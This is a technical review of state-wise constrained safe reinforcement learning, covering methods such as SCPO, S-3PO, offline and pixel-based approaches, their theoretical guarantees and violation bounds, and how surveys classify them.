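| Reachability-constrained | Worst future violation from each feasible start | No | Nothing | Local optimum |
| RESPO | Future cost, to zero where safety is possible | Yes | Nothing | Local optimum |
| Cone-constrained | Nothing; it lowers the average risk | No | Reward rises and risk falls when the gradients conflict | Near-minimal risk after finitely many updates |

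SCPO and the cone-constrained method are the only two with a guarantee for each update, but both get it by averaging over starting states, so a policy can lower its average risk and still become more dangerous from one particular start. The cone-constrained method also has no threshold, so a designer cannot specify how much risk is acceptable. SCPO's guarantee is stronger in theory because it includes a threshold, but when that threshold is zero, its exact update usually has no solution, whereas the cone-constrained update can still reduce the risk of an unsafe policy.

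The experiments do not show which approach works best. SCPO was compared with FAC, and RESPO was compared with FAC and the method of Yu and colleagues. Both comparisons set FAC's limit to zero. ALaM's baselines include FAC but no other method in the table, and the cone-constrained paper does not compare its method with any of the others.

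## Keeping the constraint during training and learning from fixed data

In the SCPO experiments, the simulated robots learned to avoid obstacles partly by running into them, which may not be acceptable for a real robot. To prevent every violation during training, a robot needs knowledge that it cannot gain by trial and error. S-3PO, a variant of SCPO, gets this knowledge from a simulator, and other methods start from a policy already known to be safe. Learning from recorded data avoids new violations during training, but the resulting policy can still violate the constraint when it is used.

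### Why prior knowledge is necessary

Suppose a robot must turn left or right at its first step. In one possible world only the left turn is safe, and in another only the right turn is. The robot has no data yet to distinguish the two worlds, so under any algorithm it turns left with the same probability $q$ in both. It violates the constraint with probability $1-q$ in the first world and $q$ in the second, and one of these is at least 1/2. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls safety "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge.

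This argument fails if the robot has a model or simulator of itself, because it can check each turn before making it. It also fails if the robot starts with a policy it knows is safe, such as standing still, but a robot that only stands still never finds out which turn is safe. To learn more without risk, it needs a rule for inferring whether untried actions are safe from the actions it has tried.

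One such rule is a bound on how quickly the cost can change. Suppose taking a bend at 10 m/s has a known cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, and the cost changes by at most 0.1 for each additional m/s. Speeds up to 13 m/s are then certainly safe. If the car tries 13 m/s and measures a cost of 0.3, it can go up to 15 m/s, and it can continue like this until the measured cost reaches 0.5. If speeds around 16 m/s are unsafe but 20 m/s is safe, the car will never learn that 20 m/s is safe.

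*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) instead extends what the agent has learned about safe actions to similar actions elsewhere. It singles out an earlier method by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), which handles unknown, random dynamics by ensuring that the agent can always return to its starting state. In the methods that Zhao and colleagues surveyed in 2023, weaker knowledge meant weaker guarantees. For example, recorded data about the dynamics supported only a probabilistic guarantee.

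### How many violations are unavoidable

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, ask how few violations a learner can get away with if it knows no safe actions. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a policy that avoids all unsafe states with certainty must exist. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, or $T=KH$ steps in total, they measure

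$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\big(c(s_h^k)-w,\,0\big),$$

where $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$. Safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones, and repeated violations all count, unlike in SCPO's maximum.

The SUCBVI algorithm initially treats everything as safe. It marks a state as unsafe only when the noisy cost measurements leave little doubt. It then works backward from these states, marking any state where every action might lead to a marked one. A car too close to an obstacle to stop is in such a state. In the remaining states, it chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those that appear safe.

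The total violation is at most of order

$$\sqrt{|S|\,T}+|S|^2|A|H^2,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from noise. After $n$ visits to a state, the learner can still be wrong about its cost by about $1/\sqrt n$. Adding this up over all visits gives about $\sqrt n$ for each state and at most about $\sqrt{|S|T}$ for all states together. The second term comes from surprises. Each combination of state, action, step and next state can surprise the learner only once, which makes $|S|^2|A|H$ surprises, and each can spoil the at most $H$ steps left in its episode.

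The average violation per step therefore tends to zero, but possibly very slowly. With 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 100 steps, the second term is 400 million. Because costs lie between 0 and 1, the total violation cannot exceed the number of steps, so the bound gives no information for roughly the first four million episodes.

Xiong and colleagues also bound the regret, the total reward lost compared with following the best safe policy from the start. The abstract gives the bound as $\sqrt{H^3|S||A|T}$ and the theorem as $\sqrt{H^2|S||A|T}$, again up to logarithmic factors. The larger bound fits the algorithm, which learns separate transition probabilities for each step of the episode.

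No algorithm can improve much on the first term of the violation bound. Xiong and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most $HK/24$ in every environment, its expected violation is of order $\sqrt{|S|T}$ in at least one. States whose cost is barely above the threshold cause the difficulty, because telling them apart from safe states takes many visits. If every unsafe state's cost exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap, the total violation stays bounded however long training lasts.

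### No violations from a safe start

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, make much stronger assumptions and prove that, with high probability, the cost stays within the threshold at every step of every episode. The learner starts with a policy known to be safe and a list of the next states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities. The costs and transition probabilities must both be linear functions of $m$ known features, so the learner can estimate them for actions it has not tried.

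The learner has to know the possible next states. If it wrongly believed that the best action might lead to an unsafe state, it would never take that action and would lose reward in every episode. If it overlooked an unsafe state that the action can reach, it would eventually end up there.

The algorithm first explores with the starting policy. After that, it allows an action only if its cost is below the threshold for every possible next state, even on a pessimistic estimate, and if each of those states still has an allowed action. To avoid becoming too cautious, it adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions whose safety is uncertain, as long as they are allowed. Its regret is at most of order

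$$\frac{mH^3\sqrt{mK}}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is a safety margin. This is the threshold minus the highest cost under the starting policy, minus an allowance for how much an action's cost can vary between next states. With a threshold of 0.5, a highest cost of 0.2 and an allowance of 0.1, the margin is 0.2. A starting policy with a highest cost of 0.35 would reduce it to 0.05 and make the bound four times as large.

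Shi and colleagues also prove that the regret of any safe algorithm is at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{mH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\ \frac{H}{24\Delta^2}\right\},$$

and conclude that the dependence on $\Delta$ is necessary. But only the second term contains $\Delta$, and this term does not grow with the number of episodes. With 10 features, 100 steps and a margin of 0.1, the first term is larger whenever the theorem applies. Whether a small margin must keep costing reward over a long training run therefore remains open.

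The shape of the set of safe actions also matters. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, give the example of a car that can either slow down and let traffic pass or accelerate and merge ahead of it, where anything in between is unsafe. A tiny change in the estimated cost can then remove the better option from the allowed actions and sharply lower the estimated value of the state. They found that an earlier regret proof by Amani and colleagues (2021) had ignored such jumps, and they repaired it for cases where the learner can shift every action gradually toward a known safe one.

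For cases like the merging car, the new algorithm first tries random actions very close to the known safe one, until its estimate of the safe set is stable. Its regret still grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, and with high probability it never violates the constraint. But it requires a known zero-cost action in every state, which again excludes states where a car is too close to an obstacle to stop.

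Other recent theory covers only the total cost of an episode, so low-cost steps can still offset high-cost ones within it. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) guarantees zero episode-wise violations if the learner knows a safe policy, which it needs to use only a logarithmic number of times. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) bounds the sum of the excess costs of all episodes, so a low-cost episode cannot offset a high-cost one.

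Vignola and colleagues make this kind of guarantee more practical for real robots, also for the expected total cost. Their method, SBSRL, draws many possible models of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if it stays within a tightened budget in all of them. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics. The theory assumes that the true dynamics differ from a prior model by at most $B$, and that some policy is safe under all dynamics within that limit. For four state variables, $B=2$ and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least 8,900 models, and far more if one of them must match the true dynamics closely.

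In practice, they found that far fewer were enough. They trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tires, starting from recorded trajectories and using a small set of neural networks instead of the models in the theory. Over three training runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs. Vignola and colleagues leave state-wise constraints to future work.

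### A filter and an imaginary cost

A safety filter that replaces unsafe actions before the robot carries them out prevents violations during training, but the policy never learns from the consequences of its mistakes and may be unsafe once the filter is removed. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with safe set guided state-wise constrained policy optimization (S-3PO), which penalizes the policy for violations that the filter prevented.

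The filter uses a safety index $\phi(s)$, which combines the robot's distance from an obstacle with how fast that distance is changing. The index rises above zero while the robot can still avoid a collision. When the policy proposes an action $a$, a simulator computes the next state $f(s,a)$. The filter then picks the closest action $a^*$ for which

$$\phi(f(s,a^*))\le\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\}.$$

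If the index is at or below zero, it must stay there. If it is above zero, it must fall by at least $\eta$ or to zero. The imaginary cost is the difference that the correction made:

$$\Delta\phi=\phi(f(s,a))-\phi(f(s,a^*)).$$

If the proposed action would have raised the index to 0.3 and the corrected action brings it to 0, the imaginary cost is 0.3. An action that needs no correction has an imaginary cost of zero. Sun and colleagues use this difference rather than the size of the correction because a slight change in steering may prevent a serious collision. In a test with four hazards, the imaginary cost led to a lower cost rate.

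S-3PO then applies SCPO's running maximum, increments and trust-region update to the imaginary cost, with a threshold of zero. SCPO's line search can reject every step that makes an unsafe policy safer but lowers its reward, so S-3PO drops the reward test during the initial updates. The policy can then become safe first and improve its reward later.

#### What the theory guarantees

The filter's guarantee applies to a vehicle-like robot that moves on a plane and has deterministic dynamics. It requires a perfect simulator, very short time steps, and a robot that can produce any combination of acceleration and turning rate within its limits. It also requires that at most one obstacle be dangerous at a time.

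Under these conditions, Sun and colleagues prove that a trajectory with no imaginary cost is the same one the robot would follow without the filter, and that the safety index never rises above zero on it. They leave open what follows if the imaginary cost is zero only on average. The result still holds with probability 1 in that case. The filter corrects an action only when doing so lowers the next safety index, so the imaginary cost is never negative, and if the average of its maximum is zero, it is zero with probability 1.

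However, an average slightly above zero guarantees very little, because a single uncorrected action can take the robot into a state it never visited during training, where its behavior is unpredictable.

The paper's main theorem states that S-3PO converges to a policy with no imaginary cost, but this is unproved. The proof cites only SCPO's Proposition 2, which limits how much reward a single update can lose and does not address convergence. S-3PO also has SCPO's problem with a threshold of zero. Once SCPO's proof is repaired, the exact update has no solution as long as the filter still has to correct the policy.

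#### Results

Sun and colleagues tested S-3PO on nine navigation tasks from *GUARD*, with two seeds each. They compared it with SCPO and four other methods without a filter, and with TRPO-ISSA, which adds the same filter to plain TRPO. The table gives the average episode cost at the end of training for seven of the tasks.

| Task | S-3PO, filter on | S-3PO, filter removed | TRPO-ISSA, filter removed | SCPO |
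|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Hazard-1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Point-Hazard-8 | 0.000 | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.070 |
| Point-Pillar-4 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.120 | 0.006 |
| Point-Pillar-8 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.691 | 0.259 |
| Swimmer-Hazard-1 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.260 | 0.392 |
| Ant-Hazard-1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.383 | 0.238 |
| Walker-Hazard-1 | 0.267 | 0.344 | 0.354 | 0.142 |

Without the filter, S-3PO had a lower cost than SCPO in six of the nine tasks. The cost fell most with eight pillars and with the swimmer and the ant, partly because S-3PO gave up some reward. The return fell from 2.42 with SCPO to 2.03 with S-3PO on Point-Pillar-8, and from 2.63 to 2.20 with the ant. As in the SCPO experiments, the return barely depends on the route, so these robots probably reached the goal less often with S-3PO.

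Sun and colleagues report zero violations during training, but their tables show violations in some tasks. On Point-Pillar-8, the cost rate over all of training was 0.0002, or about 1,200 steps of contact. The two-legged walker had a cost rate of 0.0025, a third of TRPO's, but its final episode cost was higher than TRPO's even with the filter on. The filter's assumptions are doubtful in both tasks, because several of the eight pillars may be dangerous at once and a walking robot cannot accelerate in any direction at will.

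In most tasks, the policy learned to trigger the filter less often. On Point-Pillar-8, the filter was active on 2% of steps with S-3PO, compared with 35% with TRPO-ISSA. With the walker, it was active on about 3% of steps with both methods. On Point-Hazard-1, the filter had been changing more than a quarter of TRPO-ISSA's actions, but TRPO-ISSA had no cost after the filter was removed, so many of those corrections were probably unnecessary.

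S-3PO's need for a perfect simulator limits its usefulness. With a perfect simulator of the whole task, a designer could train the robot there, where its mistakes harm nobody, and transfer the finished policy. S-3PO is more useful when the simulator can reliably predict only the robot's next movement and the rest of the training has to happen in the real world. So far, all of its experiments have been in simulation.

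### Learning from recorded data

An offline method learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without interacting with the environment, so training causes no violations, although recording the data may have caused some. The impossibility argument applies again when the trained policy first runs on a robot, because the policy may choose actions that the data do not cover.

POCE, the method of Guan and colleagues, keeps SCPO's limit on the expected maximum cost and adds a budget for the discounted total cost. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a budget of 5, the limit on the maximum would make the budget redundant only if the limit were 0.05 or less. The experiments used limits from 0.4 to 0.8, so both constraints mattered.

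The main danger in offline learning is that a network may assign a high value to an action simply because no data contradict it. POCE therefore updates its value estimates with a rule that treats recorded and unrecorded actions differently:

$$Q(\hat s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}\chi(\hat s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(\hat s',a')\big]&\text{if the recorded policy might choose }a\text{ in }\hat s,\\[4pt]\max_{\hat a}Q(\hat s,\hat a)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

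Here $\chi$ is the quantity to be added up over time, and the maximum in the second line covers only actions that the recorded policy might choose. If those actions have values of 5 and 8, any other action gets a value of 8, so it can never look better than the best of them. Applied to a cost, the same rule would be pessimistic, because it would treat any other action as being as bad as the worst of them.

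Guan and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution. They argue that each update shrinks the difference between two guesses by a factor of $\gamma$, but the second line can leave the difference unchanged. Two updates in a row do shrink it by that factor, so the conclusion holds. But the argument needs a discount below 1, and a discounted sum of increments can understate the maximum cost.

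The POCE experiments used two Safety Gym tasks, in which a point robot or a car had to reach goals among hazards, and a third task in which an ant had a speed limit. The cost of a hazard rose from 0 at its edge to 1 at its center. In some data sets, only 40% of the recorded episodes were safe. In the training curves for the point robot and the car, POCE kept the total cost within its budget of 5 and broke the state-wise limit less often than three other offline methods.

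It did not eliminate state-wise violations, though, and they became more frequent as Guan and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4.

### Learning from camera images

The methods above assume that the agent receives sensor readings such as positions, speeds or distances. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent only 64 by 64 pixel images from its own camera. One neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state $z$. Other networks predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the state is unsafe. The policy then trains mostly on trajectories that these networks generate, which reduces real violations.

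To steer the policy away from danger before a violation occurs, they train another network, $B(z)$, to be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. From one step to the next, it should satisfy

$$B(z_{t+1})-B(z_t)+\alpha B(z_{t+1})>0.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a value of 1 can fall no lower than about 0.91 at the next step, so it can shrink but never cross zero. From an unsafe state with a value of −1, the next value must be above −0.91, which moves the agent back toward safety. Control theorists call such a function a barrier function and can use it to prove that a system is safe. The function here is only "barrier-like" because training penalizes violations of the conditions but doesn't rule them out.

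In six Safety Gym tasks, the final policies had lower costs than those of LAMBDA and Safe-SLAC, which also learn a model from images but limit the total cost. There were also fewer total violations during training in all but one task. The reward was similar or better in most tasks. In a task where the robot had to push a box, all three methods earned less reward than methods without a model that had trained for ten times as long. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the box blocked the camera's view.

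They consider violations unavoidable in this setting because a single front-facing camera misses hazards beside and behind the robot. The network that recognizes unsafe states also has to learn from real examples of them, so the agent must commit some violations before it can predict others.

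## How surveys have sorted the methods since 2022

Surveys of safe reinforcement learning cover much the same methods but sort them by different properties. Zhao and colleagues' 2023 survey sorts them by when a method is safe and how its policy works. Other surveys sort by the form of the constraint, or by whether the agent has a model of its environment. The distinction between cumulative constraints, which limit a total, and instantaneous constraints, which limit single steps, is older than these schemes. According to Gu and colleagues, a 2021 survey by Liu, Halev and Liu already used it.

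### The 2023 survey

Zhao and colleagues first divide methods into those that aim for safety after convergence and those that aim for it during training. Within each group, they separate hierarchical agents from end-to-end agents. A hierarchical agent combines an ordinary policy with a filter that checks or corrects each action. An end-to-end agent has a single policy that must be safe without help. For each of 18 methods, they record whether it has a guarantee, what it assumes, how it evaluates safety and how it enforces it. One method from each group shows how the scheme works:

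| Group | Example | Guarantee | Assumption | Evaluation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After convergence, hierarchical | USL (unrolling safety layer) | No | None | Learned cost | Corrects the action |
| After convergence, end-to-end | SSAC | No | A suitable energy function | Learned future cost | Trains the policy |
| During training, hierarchical | ISSA | Yes | A perfect simulator | Simulates the next step | Searches for a safe action |
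| During training, end-to-end | Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) | Yes | Smooth dynamics and a safe first policy | Known cost | Trains the policy |

USL changes a proposed action in small steps until its predicted cost is below the threshold. SSAC learns a multiplier for each state, as feasible actor-critic does. It also penalizes actions that raise a hand-designed measure of danger, so the policy can learn to avoid a hazard before reaching it. ISSA is the simulator-based filter that S-3PO uses. The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues starts with a small region in which its policy is safe, measures the dynamics there where its model's predictions are least certain, and enlarges the region as the model improves. In a simulation, it learned to balance a pendulum without letting it fall.

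The groups reflect each method's purpose rather than its results. Zhao and colleagues put Recovery RL in the group for safety during training, but they call violations "inevitable" with it because its filter, which is learned from recorded data, may misjudge an action. The structural labels are not standard. The survey classifies RL-CBF, which corrects actions with a control barrier function, as hierarchical, but its developers call it "end-to-end" in their paper's title.

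### Two trade-offs with a common cause

The survey's first trade-off is between guarantee and scalability. Every guarantee it covers depends on assumptions about the dynamics, which are easiest to justify for simple systems. ShieldNN's filter, for example, guarantees safety only for vehicles that steer like a bicycle. UAISSA learns the dynamics from data but needs samples on a grid covering the whole state space. With ten values per variable, that takes 10,000 samples for four variables and a trillion for twelve. Lagrangian methods need no knowledge of the dynamics and apply to many more robots, but they have no state-wise guarantee.

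The other trade-off is between final safety and training safety. An agent that only has to be safe by the end of training can explore unsafe states, which may help it find a policy with a higher reward. An agent that must be safe throughout training needs more prior knowledge and can explore less. Zhao and colleagues consider final safety enough when an agent is unlikely to cause harm early in training and becomes more dangerous as its skill grows.

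Both choices depend on prior knowledge, so they are not independent. An agent that can predict the result of an action can reject it without trying it, and the same prediction can support a proof.

A filter also has a drawback that neither trade-off includes. Because it changes the agent's actions, the agent earns rewards for actions it did not choose. Zhao and colleagues warn that this distorts the reward signal and makes it hard for the underlying policy to improve.

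### From the survey's gap to SCPO

Zhao and colleagues end the survey with three open problems: the need for prior knowledge, the loss of reward, and the lack of a state-wise guarantee in any of the end-to-end methods for safety after convergence. AutoCost, for example, used an evolutionary search to find cost functions that led to policies without violations in tests, but there was no proof that this would work elsewhere.

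They also suggested a solution based on CPO, which already bounded how far the expected total cost could exceed its budget. They expected "similar derivations" to work for state-wise costs. The same group then developed SCPO this way, using the increments of the maximum cost to apply CPO's bound to state-wise costs. In the SCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues keep the survey's division into hierarchical and end-to-end methods and present SCPO as end-to-end.

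SCPO only partly provides the guarantee about the final policy that the survey called for. The exact version of SCPO would guarantee a limit on the expected maximum cost, as long as its updates have a solution, but the survey's definition of an SCMDP requires the constraints to hold with certainty. SCPO therefore avoids the trade-off between guarantee and scalability only because its guarantee is weaker.

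### Three other schemes

Gu and colleagues organize their 2022 review around five questions, called "2H3W", which ask how to find a safe policy, how much training data this takes, and what the state of applications, benchmarks and open challenges is. They divide the methods mainly into model-based ones, which use a model of the environment, and model-free ones. By default, they assume a limit on the expected total cost. A few methods they cover limit immediate costs instead, but they consider the cost of a whole trajectory natural for applications such as robot motion planning. Zhao and colleagues also use robots as an example, but argue for limiting immediate costs. Both can be right, because a robot's energy use adds up over a trip, while a collision is unacceptable however safe the rest of the trip was.

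In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues classify methods by the mathematical form of the constraint. The seven forms differ in what they limit and in whether the limit applies on average or with a given probability. About half of the 47 entries in their table limit the expected total cost. Only four, including SCPO, limit the expected cost of each step. The table also shows whether each method is safe during training, after convergence or both. Methods that are safe during training usually have a limit that must hold with certainty at each step, while methods that limit a total are usually safe only after convergence.

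Wachi and colleagues expect per-step constraints to become more useful because they are easier to handle than limits on a total. They say the easiest option for now is to use an algorithm from a shared software library, and most of these algorithms limit a total. This may help explain why researchers still use CMDPs even for problems such as collision avoidance.

The table is less reliable on guarantees. It lists SCPO as having a near-optimal policy and safety after convergence, and CPO as having neither. But SCPO's theory has the same form as CPO's, and the SCPO paper proves neither near-optimality nor convergence. The seven forms also do not include the expected maximum, so SCPO does not quite fit its category. ASCPO's constraint on a mean plus a variance is not among them either. Wachi and colleagues mention limits on the variance of the return but leave these out of their theoretical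 comparison.

In a survey that first appeared in 2025, Kushwaha and colleagues sort the methods into four groups: constrained optimization, safety shields, risk-sensitive methods and multi-agent extensions. They describe instantaneous constraints as the strictest type and give examples such as limits on the torque of a robot's motors, the dose of a drug and the voltage of a power grid. But in most of the survey, they assume a limit on the expected total cost.

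They suggest handling instantaneous constraints either with an external filter or by ending the episode in a failure state with a heavy penalty after any violation. However, a finite penalty does not rule violations out. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a violation reduces the expected reward by only 0.1, so the agent will accept this risk for any gain above 0.1.

With several agents, a state-wise limit can depend on what all of them do. If two delivery robots approach the same doorway, each may have a safe action only if the other waits. Kushwaha and colleagues model such problems as constrained Markov games, in which rewards, costs and transitions depend on the agents' joint action. In this setting, the 2023 survey's question of what an agent must know about its environment also covers what it must know about the other agents.

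### Two methods that are hard to place

S-3PO corrects unsafe actions during training but runs without a filter afterwards. In the 2023 scheme, it counts as a hierarchical method, with safety during training, while the filter is in place. Once the filter is removed, it counts as an end-to-end method, which can offer safety only after convergence. Zhao and colleagues mention methods that gradually remove a filter but place them outside the scope of their survey. Kushwaha and colleagues call this combination of hierarchical and end-to-end methods an interesting research direction.

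*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) places methods on a scale from hard to soft constraints instead of in separate groups. It recommends soft penalties during training and a hard filter during use. S-3PO does the reverse because Sun and colleagues assume that a simulator is available for training but impractical to consult once the robot is in use. Where a filter can stay on, the review's advice is safer, because there is no proof that S-3PO's policy will be safe without one. Any classification scheme needs separate entries for S-3PO in training and in use.

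SCPO is hard to classify for a different reason. Under the 2023 survey's definition, it provides neither safety during training nor safety after convergence, even in theory, because it limits only an average. If a limit on the average counts, its theory belongs under safety during training, since it covers every update. In the experiments, however, the robots learned partly by running into obstacles, as robots do under methods for safety after convergence.

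The survey's yes-or-no entry for guarantees counts both ISSA and the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues as guaranteed. ISSA's guarantee is certain if its assumptions hold, while the other method is safe only with high probability. A more useful entry would show whether a guarantee holds with certainty, with high probability or on average, as Wachi and colleagues do for constraints.

Each scheme is useful for a different question:

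| Survey | Question it helps to answer | SCPO | S-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Does the method need a model, and how much data? | Model-free | Needs a simulator for training |
| Zhao and colleagues | When is the method safe, and what must the designer know? | End-to-end, with a guarantee only on average | Hierarchical in training, end-to-end in use |
| Wachi and colleagues | What does the constraint require? | Listed under per-step averages | Certainty in the problem, an average in the algorithm |
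| Kushwaha and colleagues | Which technique does it use, and for how many agents? | Constrained optimization, one agent | Shield and constrained optimization, one agent |

A designer choosing a method should probably start with Wachi and colleagues to decide what the constraint has to mean, then use the 2023 survey to check what knowledge a suitable method requires. A method's assumptions matter more than the group a survey puts it in. For example, Wachi and colleagues list the safety layer as safe both during and after training, and Kushwaha and colleagues report that it had no violations in its original tests. But the safety layer relies on a linear cost model, and it failed on the ant in the SCPO experiments.

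### How far the SCMDP has spread

The term "state-wise" has come to be used more widely than the SCMDP model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists state-wise safety beside expected and probabilistic safety, but its chapter on the subject develops constrained MDPs. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, still describes a CMDP with a limit on the expected total cost as the usual model. *MDPO* (2026), which trains robot hands, combines a limit on the expected total cost with a "state-wise" limit on the expected cost of each step. The second limit matches the formula in the SCPO paper, whereas the survey requires the constraint to hold with certainty.

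Other researchers use state-wise constraints but don't call them that. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper on multiplier networks adds a constraint at every step to an ordinary MDP. Roknilamouki and colleagues call such constraints "instantaneous" and require them to hold with high probability. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) introduces a "safety-constrained" MDP, or SMDP, in which a state is safe if none of its costs is positive.

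Sometimes no special model is needed. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that builds graphs and must never break certain rules. The agent can check the rules before it acts, so it excludes every forbidden action, which leaves an ordinary MDP.

Similar names can also be misleading. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) abbreviates its model to "S-CMDP" and gives each state its own threshold. The threshold limits the expected discounted cost from that point on, after every history that the policy can produce. If a policy leads with equal probability to two branches with future costs of 0 and 2, a CMDP with a budget of 1 at the start allows it, but an S-CMDP with a threshold of 1 does not. Neither model directly limits the cost of a single step. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based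 Weight-Space Projection* (2025) calls its algorithm SCPO, although it doesn't use a maximum cost. The algorithm measures safety on a finite set of test runs and projects changes to the network's weights so that these measurements stay acceptable.

The November 2026 paper *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* cites the surveys by Zhao and colleagues and by Wachi and colleagues and tests ASCPO, but it formulates the problem as a CMDP. In a wargame simulator, a policy makes a single decision, either choosing a complete plan for an air strike or not launching. A mission has a cost of 1 if it breaks a limit on losses, fuel or closed airspace. With one decision per episode, the maximum cost and the total cost are the same, so an SCMDP would add little.

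The paper instead distinguishes a limit on the violation rate averaged over all scenarios from a limit on the rate in each scenario. This resembles the difference between a CMDP and feasible actor-critic, which sets a limit for each starting state. One policy trained with CPO broke a limit in 3.4% of test missions, within the allowed 5%, but all the violations were in one scenario, where the rate was 17%.

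In this setting, ASCPO's policy stayed close to random in all three training runs and ended training with a violation rate between 14% and 19%. In 82 of its 120 updates, no policy in the trust region satisfied the constraint. The researchers did not identify the cause, and they caution that their one-decision version is weak evidence of how ASCPO performs in the longer tasks for which it was designed.

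The variance term may partly explain this. With $k=7$ and a limit of 0.05, ASCPO's constraint allows violations in only about 0.6% of missions, while the methods that constrained the average allowed them in up to 5%.
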